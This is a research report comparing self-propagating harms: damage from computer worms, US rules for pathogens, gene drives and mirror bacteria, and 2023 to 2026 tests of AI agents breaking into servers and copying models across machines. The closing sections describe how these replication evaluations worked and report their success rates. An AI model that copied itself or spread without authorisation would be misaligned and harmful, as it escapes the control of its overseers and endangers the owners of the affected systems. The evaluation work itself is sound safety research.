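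They consider these figures far too high, and Johansmeyer also doubts them. The original sources give no methods. Where the sources disagreed, Johansmeyer used the highest number to show that cyber risk is lower than many people think, even with high damage estimates. At a congressional hearing in 2003, estimates of the damage from SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. One source put the damage from Melissa, a 1999 email worm, at more than $1 billion, but the plea agreement of the worm's creator put it only at more than $80 million.

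Many of the largest early estimates came from mi2g, a security company that kept its model secret and had a commercial interest in alarming numbers. Its data imply that the yearly cost of major attacks rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, whereas a survey of US organizations found a 1.6-fold rise in the cost of cybercrime. If the survey's growth rate is right, major attacks in 2003 cost about $4 billion, not mi2g's $120 billion. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the estimates from before 2005 were at least ten times too high. The usual figure for Code Red and a related worm, $2.6 billion, deserves the same caution because Moore and colleagues took it from a consultancy.

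Crosignani and colleagues (2023) wrote the only academic study of NotPetya's damage with a published method. They added up the losses reported by eight large firms outside Ukraine, which came to $1.8 billion. They then compared those firms' customers with similar companies that the attack had not affected, and found that the customers' profits had fallen by a further $7.3 billion. The $9.1 billion total may be too high, because rivals picked up some of the lost sales and other sales were only delayed. It may also be too low, because it leaves out Ukrainian companies, governments and hospitals. A cruder calculation based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about lost national income gives $2.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti give the study more weight and estimate the damage at roughly $10 billion.

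Their estimate for WannaCry is less certain. Scaling up from its cost to England's National Health Service gives about $1 billion. Assuming each infection cost about $17,000, as with NotPetya, gives $4 billion, but they treat this as an upper limit because WannaCry did less damage to each machine.

Most of the 17 worms in the dataset did not attack data. Only WannaCry, NotPetya and two email worms, ILOVEYOU and SirCam, could wipe, encrypt or corrupt files on many machines. The others mainly clogged networks, sent spam, disabled security software or attacked particular websites.

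### Worst-case versions

Halstead and Righetti estimate that worse versions of WannaCry or NotPetya could have caused about $100 billion in damage in 2017. They compared several rough methods:

| Method | Estimated damage |
|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps doubling for another 2 to 13 hours, with no kill switch or patch | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
| The whole world loses the same share of income that a minister said Ukraine lost to NotPetya | $408 billion |
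| A worm destroys 5 percent of the world's computers, counting only the cost of replacing them | $25 billion |
| Scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's for a worm that spreads by email and encrypts files | $85 billion to $193 billion |

The trillions come from assuming that growth never slows. A real worm would run short of vulnerable machines, and administrators would disconnect their networks. Damage also does not rise in proportion to infections. A company may have to close when it loses a tenth of its computers, so losing the rest adds much less. The Lloyd's scenarios, with tens of millions of infected machines, avoid some of these problems, though Lloyd's does not fully explain its calculations.

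The $100 billion figure is therefore a judgement about the order of magnitude. It is easier to show that the real attacks did far less damage than they could have. WannaCry contained a kill switch, and NotPetya could not cross between networks. The only limit that came from defenders was that many organizations had already patched the flaws both attacks used.

Halstead and Righetti think similar damage would be harder to cause today because operating systems and monitoring tools have improved. They treat $150 billion as a rough upper limit on the damage from a modern worm and $10 billion as a rough lower limit.

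### Why amateurs stopped launching large worms

Thirteen of the 17 worms in Johansmeyer's dataset appeared between 1999 and 2004. Individuals launched three of them and probably five more. Some of these people seem to have wanted to cause disruption or prove their skill, and a few may have wanted money. They did not need many resources. By one estimate, ILOVEYOU (2000) took one person two weeks to make, and it infected about 50 million machines. Once a recipient opened the worm, it sent itself to everyone in that person's address book, according to *Information Security*, testimony to the US Congress about ILOVEYOU.

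Microsoft introduced better email filters in 2003, and by 2004 they caught more than 90 percent of unwanted mail. If a filter also stops nine out of ten copies of a worm with an R of 5, R falls to 0.5 and the outbreak dies out.

Patching also improved. Microsoft began releasing patches on a regular schedule in 2003, explicitly because of the worms. In 2004 it changed the default settings of Windows XP so that far more users received the patches. The share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5 to 90 percent. Firewalls and other security tools have also got better at recognizing a worm by its behaviour, such as one device suddenly contacting many others, so they can sometimes stop a worm that nobody has seen before. According to Microsoft, WannaCry infected no known users of Windows 10, its newest operating system at the time.

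With these defences in place, a large worm usually needs an exploit that works on widely used software, gives the attacker deep control of the machine and requires no click from the victim. Such exploits are scarce. The US National Security Agency reportedly spent almost a year on the main exploit behind WannaCry and NotPetya, and governments pay millions of dollars for comparable exploits. WannaCry and NotPetya are the only worms in the dataset since 2009, and both appeared within three months of the leak of the agency's tools. This scarcity is why Halstead and Righetti focus their model of AI risk on a system's ability to write such exploits.

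However, two events are not much evidence for a bottleneck, and exploits cannot be the whole explanation. After the leak, anyone could download the tools, but no individual built a comparable worm before most organizations had patched their systems, and even North Korea's version had serious errors.

Skilled criminals also have good reasons to avoid worms. A worm attracts police attention, may hit the attackers' own country and leaves them with thousands of small ransoms to negotiate. WannaCry collected only about $250,000. North Korean hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in a targeted attack, and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange in another. These incentives do not restrain people who only want to cause destruction, so the technical barriers matter most for them.

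The dataset may exaggerate the decline. It includes only attacks with a published cost estimate above $800 million, so inflated estimates would have made it easier for early worms to qualify. Halstead and Righetti see no reason to think this bias changed over time, but they trace many of the largest early figures to mi2g, which suggests that it did. Infection counts are better evidence. Several worms from before 2005 infected more than a million machines, as did Conficker and probably the Storm Worm, but neither WannaCry nor NotPetya came close.

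### Costly attacks that did not spread

A US government review found that the most expensive large attacks that did not spread by themselves were the data thefts from the Office of Personnel Management, which cost $760 million, and the health insurer Anthem, which cost $376 million. NotPetya's $10 billion cost is not directly comparable, because most of it was losses to the victims' customers. But the eight firms' own losses of $1.8 billion were still more than twice the cost of the Office of Personnel Management theft. Halstead and Righetti conclude that NotPetya and WannaCry may be the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever.

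Money is an incomplete measure of the harm. The theft from the Office of Personnel Management exposed the security clearance records of millions of Americans, and the $760 million does not include the value of those records to a foreign intelligence service.

WannaCry and NotPetya cost an average of roughly $650 million a year from 2009 to 2025, or about 0.1 percent of Anterola and colleagues' figure for all cybercrime. But an average based on two events is unreliable, and one more worm that did $100 billion in damage would have made it ten times higher.

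## How do the rules for pathogens and gene drives treat the ability to spread?

Regulators of biological research separate hazards that spread from hazards that don't, but not consistently. In 2017, a pathogen's ability to spread was a condition for the strictest US review of research. By 2026, it was one of seven grounds on which the government could refuse to fund an experiment. The ability to spread has never been enough by itself, because every version of the rules also required serious harm.

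### Anthrax and smallpox

Anthrax hardly ever passes from one person to another, so an attack harms only the people its spores reach. Anthrax letters mailed in the US in 2001 infected 22 people and killed five. Smallpox does spread between people, and in 1972 a single traveller brought it to Yugoslavia, where it infected 175 people and killed 35. The government vaccinated about 18 million people to stop the outbreak.

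A contagious agent does not always kill more people than a noncontagious one. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, none of whom infected anyone else. That was nearly twice as many deaths as in Yugoslavia's 1972 smallpox outbreak.

Some rules don't distinguish between agents that spread from person to person and agents that don't. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans both kinds as weapons, along with toxins, which cannot reproduce. US controls on who may possess dangerous agents put the anthrax bacterium and the smallpox virus in the same top tier. Treating them alike is reasonable for rules against theft and attack, since a determined group could kill many people with either. Rules for research also have to deal with accidents. A laboratory worker who catches smallpox may start an outbreak, whereas one who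 catches anthrax will probably be the only victim.

### The US rules since 2017

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. OSTP's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017), from the White House science office, set out how agencies could end the pause. It called for special review of "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A pathogen qualified only if it was likely to be both highly transmissible, capable of "wide and uncontrollable spread" among people, and highly virulent, causing significant illness or death.

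Researchers could increase either transmissibility or virulence, but the resulting pathogen had to be high in both to qualify. A more contagious cold virus would not qualify because it isn't virulent enough, nor would a deadlier anthrax bacterium, because it doesn't spread easily between people. Pathogens found in nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were, and neither did pathogens changed during surveillance or vaccine production. Research involving a pathogen that met both criteria could still get funding if independent reviewers judged that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method would work as well.

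The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, later found the definitions "too narrow" because they put too much emphasis on pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent (NSABB, 2023). A virus that few doctors would call highly virulent could still kill millions of people if it spread widely. If it infected half of the world's 8 billion people and killed one in 500 of those infected, it would cause 8 million deaths.

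The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) lowered the threshold. A pathogen now had pandemic potential if it could probably spread widely and uncontrollably and would probably cause "moderate to severe disease" or death. The starting organism did not have to be dangerous, and helping a pathogen evade existing immunity counted as an enhancement.

This policy also created a separate category for agents that need not be able to spread. Category 1 covered experiments with listed dangerous pathogens and toxins if they were likely to produce one of nine outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, greater toxicity or resistance to treatment, and if someone could misuse the results to cause serious harm. Category 2 covered pathogens with pandemic potential. Research institutions and funding agencies oversaw both categories, but Category 2 also required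 review by the federal department above the funding agency. Making anthrax more resistant to treatment would fall under Category 1, and almost any work with the smallpox virus would fall under Category 2. This policy comes closer than any other US research policy to a stricter rule for harms that spread.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and directed officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order's definition covers work that makes an infectious agent or toxin either more able to cause disease or more transmissible.

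The replacement came more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The fourth outcome includes greater transmissibility, along with greater stability and ease of dissemination. Research that merely could produce one of the seven outcomes may go ahead if an independent panel concludes that it does not meet the definition of banned research.

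| Rule | Role of the ability to spread | Severity required | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 guidance | Required | High virulence | Special review before funding |
| 2024 policy, Category 1 | One of nine outcomes | Significant threat if misused | Review by institution and funding agency |
| 2024 policy, Category 2 | Required | Moderate to severe disease, or death | Department-level review as well |
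| 2025 order | One of seven outcomes | Significant societal consequences | Funding suspended |
| 2026 policy | One of seven outcomes | Significant negative societal consequences | Funding banned |

The rules no longer require that a pathogen spread, but they still require that it do serious harm. In 2026, a more potent toxin can qualify without infecting anyone, but a more contagious cold virus still would not qualify unless its spread had serious consequences. The policy still lists uncontrolled spread as an example of such consequences, along with damage to agricultural trade.

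The 2026 policy is not yet fully in operation. It gave funding agencies 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance. As of 16 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, included no such guidance from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, research NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous remains paused until the agency's own requirements are ready.

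### Disputes over the pathogen rules

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, gave the 2024 policy an A minus because it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He was less sure about the policy that replaced it. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as saying that the ways agencies could apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". By contrast, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the government's health preparedness agency, ASPR, calls the new policy "a single, clear standard".

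Lipsitch's complaint seems fair. The 2026 policy replaced a list of agents with a judgement about consequences, and its examples of serious consequences range from overloaded hospitals to trade losses in a farm commodity. A list is easy to apply but misses new agents. A test based on outcomes can cover them but leaves researchers unsure whether their work qualifies. The 2024 policy had used a list for Category 1 and outcomes for Category 2.

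The clearest sign of overreach is the pausing of tuberculosis research. The 2024 policy left the tuberculosis bacterium off its Category 1 list. Yet *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that about half of the 40 projects the government paused in 2025 involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the paused work was on antibodies.

Other predictions of harm to science are harder to check. ASM (2026), a society of microbiologists, warned that the new categories would hamper the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* for investing in safe facilities and training instead. The policy exempts essential vaccines and treatments. But an institution that fails to recognize and report unexpected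 dangerous results can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, which gives cautious researchers a reason to avoid research that nearly falls under the policy.

All these rules ask researchers to predict what an experiment will produce. The 2024 and 2026 policies both cover outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood" and exclude those that experts would consider possible but "highly unlikely". This cutoff is odd for a harm that spreads, because rare outcomes can account for much of the expected damage. Suppose an experiment has a one in 1,000 chance of producing the virus described above, and the virus has a one in 1,000 chance of escaping and causing a pandemic. The expected toll is eight deaths per experiment, but reviewers could reasonably call the outcome highly unlikely and exempt the experiment.

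Experts also have little to base such a prediction on. Nobody can ethically test how well a modified virus spreads among people, so researchers rely on animals and on comparisons with known viruses. Early evidence from real outbreaks can also mislead. On 14 January 2020, the World Health Organization reported that Chinese authorities had, in preliminary investigations, found no clear evidence that the new coronavirus passed between people.

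The rules have gaps that better predictions would not close. They apply mainly through federal grants, so a privately funded laboratory at an institution that receives no federal money can ignore them. The 2025 order called for a strategy to cover such research, and the 2026 policy leaves the matter to a working group.

### Gene drives

Gene drives are usually meant to spread. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half of its offspring. A gene drive raises that share, so a gene can spread through a wild population even if it makes its carriers less fit. For example, scientists hope to use drives to stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria.

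The arithmetic of a gene drive resembles that of an epidemic. In a stable population, each animal leaves two surviving offspring on average, and a rare ordinary gene passes to about one of them. If the gene cuts the number of surviving offspring by a fifth, each carrier produces an average of 0.8 new carriers and the gene dies out. A drive with the same handicap that reaches 90 percent of offspring produces an average of 1.44 new carriers per carrier, so it spreads.

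A self-sustaining drive can keep spreading until it runs out of animals to convert or resistance stops it. A self-limiting drive loses its advantage after some generations, for instance because it relies on several genetic parts that separate over time. Other designs spread only where the released animals make up a large enough share of the local population, which makes it harder for a few migrants to carry the drive elsewhere. In this report's terms, a self-limiting drive is a self-propagating harm designed to stop, though the size of the release still largely determines how far it spreads, as with a bounded harm.

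The US National Academies, in *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016), found too little evidence to support releasing gene drives into the environment, but supported laboratory research and highly controlled field trials. They recommended moving from preparation and laboratory work to field research, then staged release, then monitoring. At each stage, researchers would have to show that it was safe enough to continue.

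This sequence assumes that a field trial is smaller than a release. *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive in wild populations* (Noble, Adlam and colleagues, 2018) challenged that assumption by modelling drives that alter a population, using data from existing laboratory experiments. In the model, even the least effective drive then on record was likely to spread widely from a small release and to reach other populations even at very low rates of migration. Other researchers had argued that drives would fail in the wild because some animals would carry genes that resist them. In the model, resistance stopped a drive from taking over a large population completely, but it did not stop the drive from invading.

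Contrary to the National Academies, they concluded that nobody should develop or field-test standard self-sustaining drives in regions where the target species lives. The results come from models. A drive can invade a population without doing much damage, but the argument does not depend on how much it does. If a few escaped animals can start an invasion, keeping a trial small can't limit the consequences of a mistake, and researchers can learn safely only from contained experiments or self-limiting designs.

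US rules for gene-drive research remain separate from the list of banned pathogen outcomes. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft biosafety policy, would keep existing advice on gene-drive organisms as supplementary material.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms, but none exists. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating mirror cells, published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*. They argued that immune systems might fail to recognize such bacteria and that few natural predators could attack them, so they might spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants.

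The group called on scientists not to create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and did not consider engineered safety features sufficient reason to go ahead. But it did not ask for limits on most work with mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs and cannot reproduce. Its recommendations thus distinguish between products of similar chemistry by whether they can reproduce.

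The proposed ban on mirror bacteria is the clearest example in biology of a stricter rule for self-propagation, and it came years before anyone could build the organism. It rests on theory, since no one can observe how a mirror bacterium would behave. The 2026 US policy adopts the restriction in a footnote, which places mirror organisms under "harmful consequences" instead of transmissibility. As 虎嗅网 noted, scientists disagree about the ban, and no government has yet put one into law.

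### What carries over to software

The argument about field trials applies almost unchanged to software. Testing whether a program can spread means releasing it if the program can reach the open internet, and starting with a single copy does not make the test safe. Software testers do have the advantage that they can build a closed network of real computers with real flaws, whereas no laboratory can build a city of human hosts. The result will still depend on how closely the network matches the outside world.

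The 2017 test, which requires evidence of both spread and severity, is poorly suited to software. A pathogen's ability to spread and its effect on the body both come from its biology, so changing one may change the other. A computer worm's payload is separate from its means of spreading, so an attacker can add a destructive payload to a harmless worm without redesigning how it spreads. The test would therefore miss programs that could cause great harm after one small change. This is a reason to treat the ability to spread as a warning sign in software even when the tested version does little damage.

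Recovery is often easier for software because a company can send a fix to millions of machines at once, whereas Yugoslavia had to vaccinate people one at a time. But a fix does little good if owners do not install it, as happened with WannaCry and NotPetya.

Software is much harder to contain than a pathogen. Laboratories can lock up a virus, and only two in the world officially hold live smallpox, but leaked code can be in thousands of places within minutes, and every copy works as well as the original. Pathogen rules can also take effect after an organism is designed but before it is made. The U.S. Government's 2026 policy generally exempts purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, and applies once a researcher proposes to create or modify the agent. A computer worm can be used as soon as its code is written, so a rule for software has to take effect earlier,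 while developers are still deciding which abilities to build or release.

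## Can today's AI systems copy themselves and spread?

AI systems can break into weakly protected computers, install working models on them and, in some tests, use those models to attack the next machine. All the public evidence comes from experiments that made the job easier than it would be in the real world. No company or researcher has confirmed a case of a model copying itself outside a test, and no experiment has measured how well a model would spread on a defended network.

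### What a copy involves

A language model is a file of weights, often a very large one. To act on a computer, it also needs a harness, the software that passes the model's commands to the machine and returns the results. A model and its harness together make an agent. To copy itself, an agent has to get access to another computer, move both parts there, install the software that runs the model, and start the new copy. The harm is self-propagating only if the new copy can do the same.

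The weights are the hard part to move because they are so large. One model that researchers have used in these experiments takes up about 119 gigabytes. *Personality self replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that some agents consist mainly of small text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, containing instructions for an existing model. Those files are about two million times smaller than the weights and far easier to copy. But if such an agent relies on a model that a company hosts, the company can cut off every copy at once, which it couldn't do if each copy ran on its own set of weights.

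Researchers use the term autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) for an AI system's ability to copy itself, obtain resources and adjust to obstacles without human help.

### The first tests

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) published the first evaluation of ARA, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They built four simple agents and gave them 12 tasks. The agents completed only the easiest, but Kinniment and colleagues warned that their tests could not rule out ARA in near-future models.

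In March 2025 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems it tested could copy themselves without human help. Some used models small enough to run on a personal computer. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that one of these models succeeded in 70 percent of attempts, but that the agent already had direct access to the target. The Fudan experiment therefore tested a real skill, installing and starting a copy, but did not test whether a model could break into someone else's computer.

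A month later, Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reached a more cautious conclusion. They built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a developer's control, installing a copy on new computers and keeping it running there. They tested five leading models and found no credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the tasks and were improving quickly. For example, the models could copy weights out of simple security setups but struggled to pass identity checks or set up copies that lasted.

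The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Its chance of completing the whole process could be much lower, because it would have to pass every stage. A system with a 50 percent chance at each of four stages would pass all four only about 6 percent of the time, and outside a test it may not get ten tries at each.

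The institute later reported that success on its self-replication tests had risen from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025.

### Breaking in and copying

In May 2026 researchers at Palisade Research, a nonprofit, combined the break-in and the copying in one test. They planted a flaw in a server and told an agent to break in, find login details and install a working model with its harness. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered a request.

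| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the server | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 25 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) |

Anthropic makes the Claude models, and the Chinese company Alibaba makes the Qwen models, which are open-weight. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also reached 33 percent, up from zero for GPT-5 seven months earlier.

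All three Claude models took over the server in nearly every run, but between May 2025 and February 2026 they got better at moving a large model to the new machine and getting it working. Opus 4 usually failed to transfer the weights, and Opus 4.5 usually transferred them but could not get the model to answer. These are ordinary software installation problems, so general progress in programming may make a model better at replication even if nobody trains it to hack.

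The 81 percent figure comes from only 36 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65 to 90 percent. More importantly, Opus 4.6 installed Qwen3.5-122B rather than a copy of itself, because Anthropic keeps Opus 4.6's weights on its own computers, where the agent could not reach them. The next generation would then rely on the weaker Qwen model, which succeeded in 19 percent of its own runs. A powerful hosted model could therefore give an outbreak a good start, but how well the outbreak continued would depend on the model it installed.

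The open-weight models copied their own weights, but in most runs the researchers' software started the next attack. The closest test of self-propagation in the strict sense required the agent to launch its successor itself. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 of these runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16, or about 6 percent each.

The researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. Successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B had a success rate of 9 percent on a second target and 6 percent on a third. With one try at each target, the model would succeed on all three about once in a thousand attempts.

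The smaller Qwen3.6-27B nevertheless copied itself in a chain across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. After a single instruction, it broke into three servers in turn, each with a different kind of flaw, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then ended the experiment. The chain shows that copies of copies can work, but the experiment could not show growth because each copy had only one new machine to attack.

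These success rates exclude refusals. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62 percent of the first-stage runs, GPT-5.4 refused 56 percent of its runs, and Opus 4.6 refused 10 percent. Counting refusals as failures lowers the success rates to 7 percent for Qwen3.5-122B, 15 percent for GPT-5.4 and 72 percent for Opus 4.6. Excluding refusals seems right for open-weight models, since anyone can retrain them to comply. It is less clearly right for hosted models, whose developers can also watch for misuse and close accounts.

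The targets were easy to attack. Each server had one simple flaw and lacked both a firewall for web traffic and a system to detect intruders. It also stored login details in places where real applications rarely expose them, and the researchers told the agent which server to attack. The researchers think the main obstacle in the real world would probably be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with the graphics processors (GPUs) that large models need. Few servers on the internet have suitable GPUs, though the number is growing and capable models are getting smaller.

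### A worm that plans its own attacks

An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of exploits, so patching the flaws they target stops it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, tested a worm that uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine. The worm ran on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU.

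Guan and colleagues built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that resembled a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. They released the worm from one machine, left it alone for seven days and repeated the experiment 15 times. On average, the worm identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took administrator control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chain of copies had seven generations. The researchers say that the worm took control of 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70 percent. The 73.8 percent figure matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified.

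The worm correctly identified a machine's flaw in 82 percent of attempts but gained administrator control in only 44 percent. Guan and colleagues found that in two thirds of the failed exploitation attempts, the worm had chosen a suitable method but made mistakes in carrying it out. It still reached most of the network because it could try difficult machines repeatedly and its copies shared what they had learned. A low success rate on single attempts is therefore weak evidence that a system can't spread, at least if nobody interrupts it.

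The worm also attacked three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. By reading public information about the flaws, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm that could use a new flaw within days would leave organizations much less time to install a patch than the roughly two months they had before WannaCry.

An adaptive worm could also reach more machines than an ordinary worm, which can infect only those with one particular flaw. Its susceptible population includes every machine with any flaw it can find and use, which raises R even if each attack is less reliable.

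The experiment simplified the problem in several ways:

- Every machine had at least one planted vulnerability, which Guan and colleagues call an artificial density. A real network would mix vulnerable machines with well-protected ones.
- No software or person fought back, so an infected machine stayed infected.
- The model struggled to install its own software, so the researchers wrote special tools for the job. With these tools, the worm copied itself to 88 percent of the machines it had taken over.
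- In the main runs, all copies got their reasoning from a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers supplied. In a separate test on machines with their own GPUs, the worm installed both the model and a working copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts.

Because of the shared pool, the main runs tested the spread of the harness more than that of the model. Guan and colleagues argue that the pool did not inflate the number of machines the worm reached, but accept that it may have made the worm faster. A real worm that began with a single GPU might have to wait for computing power.

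*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the results as stronger evidence that the worm can adapt than that it can operate covertly, since the researchers deliberately did nothing to hide it. It says that dividing a network into separate parts, cancelling stolen logins, isolating infected machines and patching would still block the worm's paths. These measures also work against ordinary worms, but here defenders would have to apply them widely because no single patch would be enough.

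The worm was also slow, taking a week to reach about 20 machines, whereas Slammer reached most of its targets within ten minutes. A network of 33 machines can't show how an adaptive worm would perform on a larger network, but a program that has to reason about each target will probably never match Slammer's pace.

### Small models on cheap devices

If a worm needs a GPU server for each working model, the scarcity of these servers limits its spread. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman asked in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* whether small models could use household devices instead. They concluded that small models "may be months away" from being able to replicate on devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes.

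They reported three main experiments. In the first, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get a language model running on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on 8 of 9 hardware types. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, it installed a different model, which had 8 billion parameters.

In the second, the researchers bought 15 television boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter model across them, because no single box had enough memory. The boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a word or part of a word, so a 100-word paragraph would take about six minutes. The researchers set up the system themselves, so it shows that the hardware can run such a model but not that a model could take over the boxes.

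In the third experiment, Zhou and Freeman tested whether a worm could spread through an isolated network they had built from eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. They placed the worm on one machine and instructed it to find the others and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. It reached seven in the fifth, according to 华尔街见闻. No other open-weight model in the test completed the whole process. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

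The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists the limits that Zhou and Freeman acknowledged. The imitation devices had an open port that required no login, so the success rate is an upper bound on the real-world rate. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. The forecast that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 assumes that small models keep improving at their past rate, which Zhou and Freeman call a rough estimate.

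The separate server is the most serious of these limits. GLM-5.2 spread a smaller model rather than itself, and the smaller model could not have directed the next round. Zhou and Freeman warn that a replicator on household devices would have no central point to shut off, but switching off the server would have stopped the one they tested. Their warning applies to a small model that can direct the spread as GLM-5.2 did, and they had not found one. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

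Saxton's own experiment gives an idea of what a model small enough for one cheap device can do. He put a model with 1 billion parameters on a small home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory and gave it a list of three devices it could control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, rejected Anthropic's warning. In *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Nolan (2026) reports three of his objections: the researchers' own testing software launched the AI programs, the researchers explicitly told the programs to spread, and the machines the programs had to enter were "deliberately left unauthenticated." Kurtzer concluded that "the experiment was engineered to succeed" and that it still did not demonstrate what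 its headline suggested.

The objection about access is correct, and Zhou and Freeman had made the same point when they called their result an upper bound. Access matters because R depends directly on how many devices a worm can enter. But many devices have weak security. 华尔街见闻 cites Kimwolf, a botnet that at its peak controlled more than two million devices, mostly cheap television boxes and routers.

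The objection about instructions is weaker. An attacker who released a worm would also tell it to spread, so the instruction does not invalidate a test of what models can do. But the test provides no evidence about whether a model would spread on its own initiative.

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to take days to double in number, whereas WannaCry doubled in about 1.2 hours. The speed of the television boxes makes their estimate plausible. If an agent had to produce 100,000 tokens to set itself up on another group of devices, 15 boxes would need about three days to produce them.

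A replicator like this would also gain little computing power. 华尔街见闻 reports an estimate that two million devices in groups of 15 could run about 133,000 copies of the model, with a total output similar to that of 40 high-end GPUs. At the prices the Palisade team gives, an attacker could rent 40 such GPUs for roughly $100 to $160 an hour. Household devices would appeal to an attacker because they are hard to find and switch off, and many of their owners would never notice an infection.

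One result suggests that such a replicator could improve as it spread. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. If copies learned from earlier ones, R could rise at first instead of falling as it usually does, and observations from the first few generations would understate the risk.

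ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make systems harder to infect and to prepare for a world where replicators "are here to stay". The evidence is stronger for the first recommendation than for the second. A worm that doubles every few days gives defenders far more time than Slammer did, but the extra time will help only if someone is responsible for the infected devices.

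### How the tests compare

| Test | What did the copying | What it copied | Result | Main simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, March 2025 | 32 AI systems | Itself | 11 systems succeeded | The agent already had access |
| Palisade, May 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% of runs | One easy flaw and no defences |
| Palisade, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | A Qwen model | 81% of runs | One easy flaw and no defences |
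| Toronto, June 2026 | An open-weight model | Its harness, with the model only in a separate test | 20.4 of 33 machines on average | A flaw on every machine and no active defence |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | GLM-5.2 | A smaller model | All 8 machines in 4 of 5 trials | No login, and GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server |

The success rates in the table can't be ranked because the tests measured different things. Copying a model to a machine that the agent already controls is much easier than breaking in first, and seven days of repeated attempts give an agent more chances to succeed than a single run. The clearest trend comes from the Palisade experiment, which gave successive models the same task. Those models date from March 2026 or earlier, so the results probably understate what newer ones can do.

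### Would a model copy itself without instructions?

In all the 2026 experiments, the researchers told the system to spread. They therefore measured capability and not propensity, which needs different tests.

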